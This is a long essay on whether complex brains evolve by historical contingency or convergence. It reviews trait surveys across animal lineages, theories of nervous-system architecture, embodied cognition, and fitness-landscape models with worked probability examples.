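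Another problem is the gap between moving skilfully and thinking. Figdor (2025), in *How to build a phylogenetic bridge to charismatic cognition*, finds it unclear how the pivotal traits lead to advanced cognition. Coombs and Trestman answer that layered visual regions already make simple predictions, since they suppress expected signals and enhance surprising ones, and that later abilities could build on this. That is plausible for perception, but it leaves a large gap between a retina that filters out expected signals and an animal that can plan.

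Several critics think the survey overrated vision. Loi, Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), in *Complex cognition in context*, see a human-centred bias and want more attention to each species' own senses and surroundings. Radomski, Bruineberg and colleagues (2025), in *Giving body to the multitrait framework*, point out that even single-celled organisms move in order to sense. Coombs and Trestman respond that they also included smell, hearing and the ability to combine senses, and that none of these was unique to the three lineages. They add that echolocation evolved hundreds of millions of years after sharp eyes, in brains already adapted for vision.

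Klein, Barron and Halina raised a more basic objection, arguing that changes in brain architecture drove the changes in behaviour and cognition, and that efficient use of resources is enough to explain them. Coombs and Trestman agree that layers save wiring by shortening the distance between connected cells, but they doubt that an animal without high-resolution eyes would have any use for so many layers. On their view, layers may be a forced solution, as the most efficient way to process a detailed image, but only for lineages that have evolved eyes capable of forming one.

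### Did the choice of traits build in the result?

Coombs and Trestman included only traits that all three complex lineages have. They left out body segmentation, colour vision and a common structure in the smell regions of brains because molluscs lack them. This selection guaranteed that the three lineages would share every trait in the survey. The informative result is that the other 14 lineages mostly lack the advanced traits.

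They also deliberately included traits that Trestman had proposed as important for complex cognition, such as flexible limbs, image-forming eyes and the ability to manipulate objects. But this didn't settle the outcome. Object manipulation and movement in three dimensions were more widely shared than his hypothesis predicted, and annelids scored surprisingly high.

The scoring rule may have favored lineages with more species. Coombs and Trestman credited a lineage with a trait if at least one member had it, so a lineage could score all nine advanced traits without any single species having them all. Arthropods have an enormous number of species, which gave them many chances to score. But species count can't be the main explanation, because cephalopods have only about 800 living species, while nematodes and flatworms have around 20,000 each and none of the pivotal traits.

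The selection of traits is a more serious problem for the question of architecture, because a survey that drops every trait missing from one of the three lineages can't measure how much their brains differ. Coombs and Trestman also left out some brain features that may be important for cognition, such as the circuits that assign value to rewards, because these are hard to identify across distant groups. Their results are good evidence that complex minds tend to come with a certain kind of body and visual system, but much weaker evidence about whether those minds remember, decide or reason in the same way.

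### Repetition or rarity?

Complex minds have three independent origins among about 34 bilaterian phyla, so their evolution is both repeated and rare. This rarity is evidence against the idea that lineages readily evolve complex minds, but not against the idea that those minds share a design.

The phyla are also poor substitutes for repeated trials, because many consist of small, slow or parasitic animals for which a large brain would probably be a net disadvantage. Turner and colleagues suggested in their commentary that complex environments drove the evolution of complex brains. Coombs and Trestman find this useful as a general explanation of the three successes, but ask whether the other lineages lived in simpler environments.

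Even a perfect match between three lineages would be good evidence only against a large number of equally likely designs, and weak evidence against two or three. Suppose there were *k* equally accessible designs for a complex mind and each lineage arrived at one independently. The second and third lineages would each match the first with probability 1/*k*, so all three would match with probability 1/*k*². That is 1% if there are ten designs, but 25% if there are two. The evidence would be weaker still if the lineages had inherited a tendency towards the same design.

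### When convergence is evidence of general constraints

Powell and Mariscal try to separate convergences that count against Gould's view from those that don't. They call an outcome radically contingent if it depends on events that would be unlikely to recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. In a robustly convergent system, lineages can reach many of the same outcomes from very different starting points.

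They also describe a mixture of the two. Animals within a class or phylum share ways of building a body, which limit the forms they can easily evolve, so their lineages may repeat one another. Different phyla have different limits and may evolve different forms. An observer who looked only within one phylum would see a lot of convergence, even though this is the pattern we would expect if Gould were right.

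If lineages with very different developmental machinery evolve the same solution, physics or the demands of the task probably favour it, and we can expect it in other histories of life too. If they share the machinery, as primates and marsupials do for colour vision, the repetition is weaker evidence that the solution is favoured in this way. Many of the best-known cases are therefore uncertain evidence, since *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) notes that classic examples often involve close relatives.

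Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods separated more than 550 million years ago, which strengthens the case that their similarities evolved independently, but the developmental genes they share weaken it. Coombs and Trestman report that the same gene networks appear to control limb development in vertebrates and invertebrates, and that the same is true of eyes. The eye network also helps form nearby parts of the head and the brain regions that receive visual signals. Sharp eyes and layered visual regions may therefore occur together partly because the three lineages inherited a common way of building them. Coombs and Trestman accept that they can't determine from their framework whether complex brains evolved once or several times, and they think both selection and inherited gene networks contributed to the convergence.

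But inheritance can't be the whole explanation. All the bilaterian phyla seem to have started with much the same genes, yet most never evolved the full set of pivotal traits. These shared genes may have made the design possible, while selection or chance determined which lineages evolved it. The evidence for general constraints is strongest for the eye, because physics allows only a few ways of focusing light into an image. It is weaker for the rest of the brain, where we know of no comparable limit on how memory or decision-making can work.

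## Positions between the two: early architecture limits what can evolve later

History might matter a great deal at a few points in the evolution of brains and much less in between. A lineage that reorganises its nervous system changes which abilities its descendants can evolve. Separate lineages with similarly organised brains might then evolve much the same abilities. Barron and colleagues develop this idea in detail.

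### Five ways to organise a nervous system

Their model is the "major transitions" that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified in the history of life, such as the origin of chromosomes. Genes on the same chromosome replicate together, which reduces conflict between them, so selection could have favoured chromosomes for that reason alone. But once organisms had chromosomes, they could evolve networks of interacting genes, which separate replicating molecules could not.

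Most earlier accounts of transitions in cognition identified them by new abilities, such as imagination or language. Barron and colleagues think this leads to a dilemma. If a new ability helped the animals that first had it, ordinary selection explains it and there is no need to talk about transitions. If it helped only their distant descendants, its origin is unexplained, because selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits. A change in how information moves through the brain avoids the dilemma, because it can have an immediate benefit and also make different abilities possible later. Barron and colleagues propose five such changes, each of which produced a new type of architecture.

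The simplest type is *decentralised*. Hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has a net of nerve cells and no brain, and its senses act on nearby muscles. The net contains three separate groups of neurons: one narrows the body, one pulls it into a tight ball, and one stretches it out in response to light. An animal that relied on chemicals diffusing through its body would be unlikely to evolve several specialised networks like these, because it would first need a basic nerve net from which they could develop. Animals with this architecture can also evolve simple learning, such as ceasing to respond to a repeated harmless stimulus.

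In a *centralised* nervous system, such as a flatworm's, clusters of nerve cells in the head receive signals from the main sense organs and send commands down cords that run the length of the body. Because information from different senses meets in one place, worms can evolve forms of learning that combine the senses or take account of context. A central brain can also coordinate a body with limbs.

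Insects such as the fruit fly have a *recurrent* architecture, dominated by loops. The loops allow new kinds of working memory and let an animal learn how events separated in time are related. They also help an insect tell its own movements from movements in the world. When a fly turns, everything it sees appears to swing the other way, but a copy of the command to turn can go back to the visual system and cancel the effect.

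Vertebrates and cephalopods have a *laminated* architecture, in which several looped systems work on the same information in parallel and influence one another. The term refers to the flow of information, not to physical layers, so birds qualify even though their pallium is clustered rather than layered. In mammals, loops through the basal ganglia, deep in the forebrain, help to pick a goal, while loops through the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, refine the movements needed to reach it. With practice, some of the control shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum. Overlapping pathways also make further evolution easier, since one can take on a new function while another keeps performing the old one, like the duplicated genes in Jacob's account of tinkering.

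The fifth type is *reflective*, and Barron and colleagues give the human brain as the only example. In computing, a reflective program can read and change its own code. Similarly, a person who learns the rules of long division can carry out familiar operations in a new order without evolution first rewiring the brain. Language makes this much easier because people can give one another instructions. Barron and colleagues take no position on whether reflection requires language or language requires reflection.

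### Why efficiency could be enough

Each new architecture may have spread only because it did existing jobs with fewer resources, so the first animals to have it may have had no new abilities. Suppose ten parts of a body need to exchange signals. If each part sends a fibre to every other, the animal needs 10 × 9 = 90 fibres. If each part has one fibre to a central hub and one from it, the animal needs only 20. Adding an eleventh part takes another 20 fibres in the first arrangement and two in the second.

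Loops save material in a different way. A signal that passes through ten layers of neurons gets ten rounds of processing. If every round does the same thing, a network can send the signal through one layer ten times and use a tenth as many neurons, although that layer can't take a new signal until it has finished. A loop can also vary the number of rounds, while a fixed stack of ten layers can't do more than ten. This advantage may have played no part in the loop's origin, but it lets the animal stop early when a problem is easy, or keep going and get a more accurate answer when it is hard.

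These savings have drawbacks. An animal with a central brain is more vulnerable to a single injury, and looped networks are harder to train. Barron and colleagues therefore call the transitions cumulative but not progressive. Each builds on earlier ones, but a small, short-lived animal may do better with the simpler design, and a nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal.

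The worked examples of efficiency cover only the first three architectures. This limits what they can explain about the most capable minds, because running several loops in parallel is not obviously more efficient than running one. Even for the first three, the arguments show only that a change could have happened by ordinary selection. Barron and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their explanations "how possibly" explanations and offering them as hypotheses to test. Nervous systems leave few traces in the fossil record, so the best tests may be measurements of how much energy different networks use in living animals.

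### Why a lineage would rarely go back

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry described major transitions as contingently irreversible, meaning that they could in principle be reversed, but what has evolved since makes this unlikely. Mitochondria, for example, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, so they are very unlikely to live independently again.

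Barron and colleagues think that path dependence makes brain architectures hard to reverse. Once a lineage has evolved abilities that depend on signals looping back through the brain, a mutant whose signals travel only one way would lose them, because the older architecture can't easily reproduce what the newer one does. Learning may add to the effect, because a population that can adjust its behaviour to new conditions loses fewer members and so keeps more genetic variation for later selection to act on.

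This is path dependence in Desjardins's sense, since each change alters the probability of later ones. Order matters too, because loops become powerful only in a nervous system that is already centralised. But it is a mild form of the contingency thesis, because it limits which abilities a lineage can evolve next and leaves open whether other lineages will go through the same sequence.

If the changes really are hard to reverse, some of them probably happened several times. Nematodes are more closely related to insects than to vertebrates or octopuses, and flatworms are more closely related to octopuses than to insects or vertebrates, yet both have the centralised design. If no lineage ever went back, the common ancestor of all these animals had at most a centralised nervous system, so insects, vertebrates and cephalopods must each have evolved loops separately, and vertebrates and cephalopods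 must each have evolved lamination. That would be a lot of convergence on architecture, at least by a coarse description. Alternatively, the common ancestor already had loops as the main route of information flow, and nematodes and flatworms lost them. The change would then not have been so hard to reverse, at least for small animals that had little use for the extra abilities.

### Powell on recurring minds and rare cultures

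Other writers accept both contingency and convergence but apply them to different traits. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020, published as Russell Powell), Rachell Powell partly agrees with Gould that accidents of history had a large effect on which animal bodies exist. But she argues that minds are an important exception, because minds of a certain kind evolve repeatedly.

In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Powell said that an animal with that kind of mind perceives a single scene in which objects have positions and properties. It sorts the objects by what they mean for its survival, for example as food, predators or obstacles. She thinks that arthropods, cephalopods and vertebrates all evolved such minds independently. Her favourite evidence comes from bees, which can learn to tell whether two shapes are the same or different and then apply the rule to smells.

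Powell also answers a standard problem with arguments about how common intelligence is. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved at least once, so the human case is almost no evidence either way. But we could have asked it on a planet where intelligence had evolved only once, so finding several independent origins on Earth is evidence that minds evolve readily.

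This is a good argument, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. Our existence also guarantees the existence of our distant ancestors. If the ancestor we share with bees and octopuses happened to have features that made complex brains easy to evolve, all three lineages benefited from the same luck. Powell and Mariscal noticed a similar dependence in plants. Many features that evolved repeatedly in plants rely on animals to carry pollen or seeds, so those convergences depend on the earlier evolution of suitable animals.

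Powell thinks that cumulative culture, the ability to keep innovations and improve on them over generations, is different. Powell points out that our ancestors probably had language, cooperation and the other usual ingredients for hundreds of thousands of years before their culture began to accumulate. Powell estimates that for about 99% of human history, people had no more effect on their surroundings than other social carnivores, and they could easily have died out. Conway Morris, by contrast, believed that even humans were close to inevitable, and wrote in *Life's Solution* that without us "something more-or-less identical would have emerged sooner or later".

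She estimates that one could list 30 or 40 separate adaptations that contributed, such as free hands. Walking upright may have spread because it used less energy than knuckle-walking, and millions of years passed before our ancestors made much use of their hands for fine work. Powell sees such slow, accidental assembly as typical of contingency.

The long delay is fair evidence that intelligence doesn't lead quickly to cumulative culture. The list of adaptations is less convincing because, as with Gould's what-ifs, other routes might lead to the same result. The fact that only one species on Earth has such a culture is also weak evidence. The first species to have one will probably be the first to ask the question, and farming is only about 10,000 years old, so a second species has had very little time to catch up.

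A critical reviewer of the book objects more broadly that Powell ignores contrary evidence and rival approaches at several key points, and thinks the argument shows at best how minds might have become common. The reviewer also finds the argument human-centred, because Powell measures other animals against humans while still treating humans as unique.

Powell doesn't seem to have answered the review directly, but she has addressed the charge of human-centredness elsewhere. Powell and Mikhalevich (2023), in *Wonderful Mind*, argue that convergence helps to counter the idea that evolution progresses towards humans, and that traces of this idea make researchers reluctant to recognise minds in distant lineages. In the interview with Carroll, Powell made the same charge against Gould. He reasoned that without the asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs there would have been no intelligent mammals,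 and so no intelligence. But birds are living dinosaurs, and many are very capable. This is a reasonable defence against that charge, but it doesn't address the complaint about ignored evidence.

### Thinking with a particular body

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) make a similar criticism of much of comparative psychology. Researchers often treat cognition as something that happens between the senses and the muscles. On this view, an animal forms internal representations of the world, processes them and sends the result to its limbs, so animals with quite different bodies could in principle perform the same operations. Differences in eyesight or limbs are then only confounds to control for in experiments.

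Barton and Barrett think those differences are part of what evolved. They also think researchers draw the abilities they look for in other animals, such as planning, reasoning and executive control, from the study of humans. Psychologists have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but nobody compares humans with crows in this way. Claims that intelligence has converged may therefore amount to judging other animals by human standards.

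Part of their evidence comes from brain anatomy. The first visual area of the macaque's cortex is 51% the size of the human one, but the visual areas later in processing are only 14% the size of ours. These later areas also contribute to attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is hard to separate seeing from thinking.

Other evidence comes from behaviour. In one experiment with three species of primates, how well the animals followed a sleight-of-hand trick depended on how opposable their thumbs were. Human infants who watch someone hide a toy in a new place often keep reaching for the old one, but some who fail this test pass it when they are standing up, or when experimenters put weights on their arms. Barton and Barrett argue that a change of posture shouldn't matter if the infant has a stable internal idea of the object. Their argument goes a little too far, because the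 infant might have a weak memory of the new hiding place that competes with a habit of reaching for the old one, and the weights might disrupt the habit.

*Heliconius* butterflies are a clearer case. They remember routes between the flowers they feed on, and the parts of their brains that store memories have grown much larger than those of their relatives. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, report that these butterflies have better long-term visual memory than other species but are no better at learning smells. So they evolved better memory for one sense rather than better memory in general.

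The octopus is the hardest animal to understand in human terms. Its soft body can bend almost anywhere, and most of its neurons are in its arms. The arms keep making complex exploratory movements even after amputation. The brain regions that control its movement lack the map of the body found in mammals. Intelligent behaviour in octopuses and apes may therefore come from quite different processes.

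Barton and Barrett accept some convergence. They agree that arthropods, cephalopods and vertebrates independently evolved complex brains along with complex movement, and that many animals face the same general problems, such as putting actions in the right order. But they expect the mechanisms to vary. They disagree with Barron and colleagues about the role of the senses, which they think the five-architecture scheme makes secondary to central computation.

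The disagreement is sharpest over fish. Relative to body size, fish have brains about a tenth as large as those of birds and mammals, yet they manage many of the same tasks. To explain this, Zegni Triki and colleagues suppose that all these animals have similar amounts of cognition, and that life on land and in the air requires much more brain for sensing and moving. Barton and Barrett agree that sensing and moving account for much of the difference in brain size, but they don't think we can subtract these functions and compare the remaining cognition.

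Defenders of convergence can best answer the charge of human-centredness with a comparison to eyes. Powell told Carroll that if biologists defined vision by exactly how the human eye works, they would have to conclude that octopuses can't see. She would start with a rough description of what a trait does in humans, look for the trait in other animals, and revise the description based on what she finds, so humans needn't remain the standard. Coombs and Trestman also reject the charge in replying to their own critics, and they define complexity by a general measure that applies to whole animals.

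Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, add a way to test such claims. Suppose a certain kind of flexible behaviour goes with complex cognition in a certain kind of environment, across several distant lineages with different bodies. If another lineage shows the same behaviour in the same kind of environment, that is some reason to think it has similar cognition, even if experiments on that lineage can't decide the matter. They also note that judging other species by a human standard can hide convergence. For example, when honeybees were found to learn very fast, researchers stopped treating learning as a mark of intelligence.

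This reply works well for function, since an octopus and a monkey can both see and remember despite their different bodies. But Mikhalevich and colleagues accept that simple and complex mechanisms may produce the same flexible behaviour, which is close to what Barton and Barrett argue. To show that two lineages have converged on an architecture, researchers have to examine the processes themselves, as Hahn and colleagues did when they recorded from crows' neurons. The match they found with monkeys counts against the view that processes vary whenever bodies do, although both species were doing the same visual task.

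### What each position predicts

Gould thought that if every replay of evolution closely resembled what really happened, we should conclude that it "pretty much had to occur" (quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*). But whether two outcomes resemble each other depends on how much detail we compare. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, argues that evolution can be unpredictable at the level of mutations and still show some predictability at higher levels over long periods. The positions differ partly in the level at which they expect outcomes to match. Few of these writers discuss all three kinds of evidence in the table, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

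| Position | If evolution ran again | Brains that evolved separately | How well different designs perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency (Jacob, Gould, Beatty) | Architectures differ between runs, even from the same start | Similar abilities often depend on different algorithms and circuits, which reflect ancestry | Several designs do about equally well, or a lineage keeps a worse one |
| Convergence (Conway Morris, McGhee) | The same few architectures evolve from many starting points | Algorithms match even where inheritance can't explain it | The designs that recur beat the alternatives under the same limits |
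| Early architecture limits later evolution (Barron and colleagues) | Lineages acquire architectures in a certain order and rarely go back | Information flows in similar ways through different anatomy | Each architecture has its own costs, so a simpler one suits some animals better |
| Minds recur, cumulative culture is rare (Powell) | Bodies differ, minds recur, and few or no runs produce cumulative culture | Functions match, but mechanisms may not | Different mechanisms can do the same job, and humans owe their advantage mainly to culture |
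| Cognition depends on the body (Barton and Barrett) | Some behaviour recurs, but the processes behind it depend on bodies and senses | Processes differ along with bodies and senses | No single scale applies, and scores depend on how well a task suits the animal |

The disagreements come down to five questions:

1. Can selection move a lineage to a different architecture once many of its abilities depend on the one it has?
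2. When populations start out alike and face the same demands, how often do they end up with the same design, and at what level of detail?
3. Do brains that evolved separately share algorithms and circuits as well as functions, and did they inherit any of what they share?
4. Does one architecture outperform others that have the same energy, space and time?
5. Can researchers compare cognition across species without also comparing their bodies and senses?

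## Can selection leave a design once a lineage has it?

A lineage may fail to reach a better design even when the mutations for it keep arising, because each mutation may be harmful until the others are in place. Biologists study this problem with fitness landscapes, which map each possible genotype to its reproductive success. When Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932, he worried that selection would take a population up the nearest peak and leave it there, however low the peak. Biologists can now measure small landscapes and check how often this happens.

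### A landscape with three genes

Suppose three genes each have an old version, written 0, and a new version, written 1, so that genotype 010 has only the second mutation. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ in one gene.

| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1.00 | 100, 010 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 110 |
| 010 | 1.05 | 110, 011 |
| 001 | 0.95 | 000, 011 |
| 110 | 1.20 | none |
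| 101 | 0.90 | 100, 001, 111 |
| 011 | 1.40 | none |
| 111 | 1.15 | 110, 011 |

A population starts at 000, and mutations are so rare that it takes one step at a time. It moves only uphill, and the probability of each step is proportional to the gain. The first mutation adds 0.10 and the second adds 0.05, so the population moves to 100 with probability 2/3 and to 010 with probability 1/3. From 100 the only way up is to 110. From 010 the population can gain 0.15 by moving to 110 or 0.35 by moving to 011, so the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The chances of ending at each peak are:

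- 110: 2/3 + (1/3 × 0.3) ≈ 77%
- 011: 1/3 × 0.7 ≈ 23%

Most populations therefore stop at 110, a local peak, although 011 is the best genotype. The cause is sign epistasis, in which the other genes determine whether a mutation helps or harms. The third mutation, for example, lowers fitness by 0.05 at 000 but raises it by 0.35 at 010. To get from 110 to 011, a population has to lose the first mutation and gain the third, and either change alone is harmful even though the two together are beneficial. This pattern is called reciprocal sign epistasis, and no landscape of this kind can have two peaks without it. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) explains that a landscape can nevertheless contain a lot of it and still have only one peak.

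The example is path-dependent in Desjardins's sense, since the chance of reaching the best genotype is 23% at the start and either 0 or 70% after the first step. But populations that miss it still reach a fitness of 1.20, compared with the maximum of 1.40. Srivastava and colleagues propose judging a landscape by the average final fitness of its populations as a share of the maximum. Here that is 0.77 × (1.20/1.40) + 0.23 × 1, or about 89%. That level of fitness is enough for the contingency thesis, which requires only that the designs be viable.

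### How many peaks to expect

The simplest model of a rugged landscape gives every genotype a random fitness, independent of the others. With *N* genes in two versions each, there are 2^*N* genotypes, and each has *N* neighbours. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all its neighbours. It and its neighbours are equally likely to be the fittest of the *N* + 1, so it has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being a peak. The expected number of peaks is therefore 2^*N*/(*N* + 1). Three genes give 8/4 = 2, the number in the example. Ten genes give 1,024/11, or about 93, and twenty give almost 50,000.

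Many of these peaks are high. If a genotype's fitness is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average peak has a fitness of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), or about 0.92 for ten genes.

Real landscapes are usually less rugged than this, because similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness. In the random model, changing one gene gives the whole organism a new random fitness. In a real organism, most of the parts still work after a mutation, so the mutation often has a similar effect in many genotypes. If the effects of mutations added up, there would be only one peak. According to Srivastava and colleagues, most small landscapes that biologists have measured fall between these two extremes. Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin (2011), in *Predictability of Evolutionary Trajectories in Fitness Landscapes*, also found that landscapes from a model of protein folding, and some from experiments, were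 significantly smoother than random ones.

The number of peaks in a fitness landscape is a poor guide to whether populations get stuck. In May 2026 Daniel Oros and Joachim Krug reported that random landscapes are easy to climb. For long sequences with four possible versions of each site, as in DNA, about 53% of all genotypes have an uphill path to an average peak. Landscapes in which each gene interacts with only a few others have fewer peaks, but long uphill paths can be much rarer in them, because the same bad combinations of genes block the way whatever the other genes are.

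Even when an uphill path exists, a population may not take it. Higher peaks can generally be reached from more genotypes, but a 2025 study by Li and Zhang concluded that this alone doesn't make populations likely to reach them. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) still describes very rugged landscapes as generally harder to climb, with some easy exceptions.

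### Few routes to one peak

Many bacteria carry a gene for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations in one version of this gene together raise resistance to a newer drug, cefotaxime, about 100,000-fold. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, built all 32 combinations of the five mutations and measured the resistance of each. The mutations could arise in 120 different orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, half of all populations would follow two of those 18 orders.

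Much of the epistasis comes from a trade-off between how well the enzyme breaks down the drug and how stable it is. A mutation called G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but also less stable and more likely to clump. On its own, G238S raised the dose that the bacteria could withstand from 0.088 to 1.4 micrograms per millilitre. Another mutation, M182T, makes the enzyme more stable. This helps only when something else has made the enzyme less stable, so M182T had no detectable benefit alone but raised the dose from 1.4 to 32 when added to G238S.

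The landscape behind this result has only one peak, so any population that keeps improving through these five mutations ends up with all of them. The order of the mutations greatly affects the route but doesn't change the destination, although the result is sometimes mistaken for evidence that history decides the outcome. Weinreich and colleagues inferred that a replay of protein evolution might be surprisingly repetitive. That goes a little beyond the data, because they picked five mutations already known to work well together, and a wider search might have found other peaks.

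### Many peaks, but easy climbing

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues searched more widely in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). They edited nine DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli*, made nearly all of the 4^9 = 262,144 possible variants, and measured how well each grew in the antibiotic trimethoprim. In about 93% of the variants, the gene's enzyme didn't work. The landscape had 514 peaks, similar to the number in a maximally rugged model. The bacteria grew less well than ordinary *E. coli* at 408 of these peaks, and only 74 peaks were high.

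When Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations from random starting points, 76.5% reached a high peak, usually after five or six mutations. By Wright's reasoning, most should have ended up on low peaks. Uphill paths led to a typical high peak from 69% of the 135,178 variants in the landscape, but to a typical low peak from only 28. Nearly all the high peaks can be reached from the same large set of variants. According to Papkou and colleagues, this is because these peaks all have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the same position in the enzyme.

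Chance largely determined which high peak a population reached. Populations that started from the same variant ended at about 30 different high peaks on average, so the function was fairly predictable but the exact DNA sequence was not. This could matter later, because some of the peaks also give resistance to a modified form of the drug and at least one probably doesn't. If doctors switched to that form, bacteria that had done equally well until then would evolve in different directions.

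Two other studies have reported similar findings. The review *How far can you go?* describes one by D'Costa and colleagues, who studied the same enzyme and found extensive epistasis but also a highest peak that evolution could reach from most starting sequences. Srivastava and colleagues cite the other, a 2024 study of a bacterial protein that switches genes on and off. Still, biologists have mapped few landscapes in this much detail, and nearly a quarter of Papkou's simulated populations did not reach a high peak.

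### When the climb takes too long

Even without local peaks to trap it, a population can fail to reach the best genotype because the climb may take too long. Suppose that, in a different three-gene landscape, fitness rises in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genotype differs from the next by one gene, so a population that starts at 000 can take seven steps to reach 100, even though 100 is only one mutation away from 000. With *n* genes, the longest climb of this kind has 2^*n* − 1 steps, which is 1,023 for ten genes. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) discusses the general version, which comes from a 1972 paper by the mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty.

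In this example, a population that always took the steepest step would go straight to the top. In 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev constructed single-peaked landscapes where even that rule takes too long to reach the peak. Srivastava and colleagues describe one with only 120 genes. If a beneficial mutation spread through the population every second, reaching the peak would still take longer than the age of the universe. Kaznatcheev's landscapes have no reciprocal sign epistasis, which guarantees a route of at most 120 uphill steps. But selection depends only on the next step, so nothing keeps the population on the short route.

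In other landscapes, every uphill path from certain genotypes is exponentially long. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) showed this for some standard models of rugged landscapes. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) found that it can happen even when genes interact in a fairly simple pattern, a chain of eight-gene groups in which each group interacts only with the groups next to it.

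Mathematicians have also found conditions that keep the climb short. If each gene's effect is independent of the others, a population needs at most one step per gene. If the interactions between genes form a tree, with no loops, *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) proves that any uphill route reaches a peak in few steps, at most 55 for ten genes. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) covers the case where every interaction involves at least one of a few central genes. If the population always takes the steepest step, the time to reach a peak then grows only in proportion to the number of genes. If it takes uphill steps at random, the time grows with the square of that number.

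Nobody knows whether the slow landscapes exist in nature, and Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real organisms from their models, which leave out a great deal. But the models do weaken one argument for good design. Even if a single best architecture existed and every step towards it were beneficial, it wouldn't follow that any lineage has had time to reach it.

### Entrenchment and the laryngeal nerve

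These models treat a genotype as a string of letters, but animals develop in stages, and later stages build on earlier ones. In the 1980s the philosopher William Wimsatt argued that this makes early steps in development hard to change. He called the effect *generative entrenchment*.

Suppose a mutation alters an early step in an embryo's development, and each later step that depends on it has a 95% chance of still working. With one dependent step, the embryo has a 95% chance of developing normally. With 20, the chance is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and with 100 it is about 0.6%. This calculation is crude, because embryos can often compensate for a disturbance. But it shows how an arrangement that was once easy to replace could become almost permanent as evolution adds more parts that rely on it, even if it was never the best one available. Crick explained the genetic code in the same way.

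Entrenchment is mainly a selective constraint rather than a shortage of variation. Wagner (2011) distinguishes genetic constraints, where a genotype's mutants can produce only some of the possible forms, from selective constraints, where other forms arise but selection removes them. For example, researchers can induce mutations that produce zebrafish with a single central eye, but these fish die.

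The best-known example of an entrenched layout is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side, its fibres run from the brain down into the chest, loop under the aorta near the heart, and go back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long.

The usual explanation starts with fish, in which the corresponding nerve runs fairly directly to the gills and passes behind one of the arteries that supply them. As the ancestors of land vertebrates evolved necks, the heart and its arteries ended up further from the head, and the nerve stayed hooked behind its artery. Each time the neck grew a little longer, the nerve became only slightly longer. A shorter route would have required the embryo to lay out its arteries and nerves differently, at a stage when much of the head and chest depends on that layout.

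A rare human condition supports part of this account. In fewer than 1% of people, the nerve on the right side goes straight to the voice box, almost always because the artery it normally loops around has developed abnormally. Most of these people have no symptoms, so development can produce a direct nerve that works. The difficulty seems to be producing one without rearranging a major artery. The detour may also be less wasteful than it looks, because the nerve sends branches to the windpipe and gullet on its way back up. Biologists often cite the vertebrate retina as a similar legacy, though they dispute how much of a disadvantage its layout is.

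### Ways off a local peak

A population can leave a local peak in several ways, including genetic drift, which is random change in how common each version of a gene is. In the first example, a population at 110 could drift down to 111, which is only slightly less fit. If it then moved uphill by the same rule as before, it would reach 011 five times out of six.

The step down is only likely in a very small population. For organisms with one copy of each gene, a standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives a single new 111 mutant about a 7% chance of taking over a population of 10, about a 1 in 48,000 chance in a population of 100, and practically zero chance in a population of 1,000. Some drift may be useful, though. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations in which populations of intermediate size often reached higher first peaks than very large ones.

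Large populations can also acquire both changes without first becoming less fit as a whole. A few 111 mutants will be present at any time, even though selection keeps them rare, and one of their offspring may acquire the second change and become 011, which is fitter and can then spread. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. Sex makes it harder, because a rare 011 individual has to mate with the majority type, and its offspring may inherit only one of the two changes.

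Gene duplication can let a lineage leave a design without getting worse first, because the spare copy can pass through versions that would otherwise be harmful. Selection normally keeps proteins close to what already works, and *Synonymous Genes Explore Different Evolutionary Landscapes* calls duplication the best example of relaxed selection.

A genotype that is stuck when we consider only a few mutations may not be stuck when we consider more. A peak has to be fitter than all its neighbours, and each extra gene adds a neighbour that might be fitter. Wu and colleagues discuss indirect paths in proteins, where a population gains a mutation that helps it past an obstacle and later loses that mutation. But Papkou and colleagues found that such paths made little difference in the landscape they studied.

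Neutral networks work in a related way. Many genotypes can produce the same trait, and a population can drift among them without losing fitness, which brings different traits within one mutation. If fitness is random and *e* other traits lie within one mutation of a connected network, the network is a peak with probability 1/(*e* + 1). With 99 other traits in reach, that probability is only 1%.

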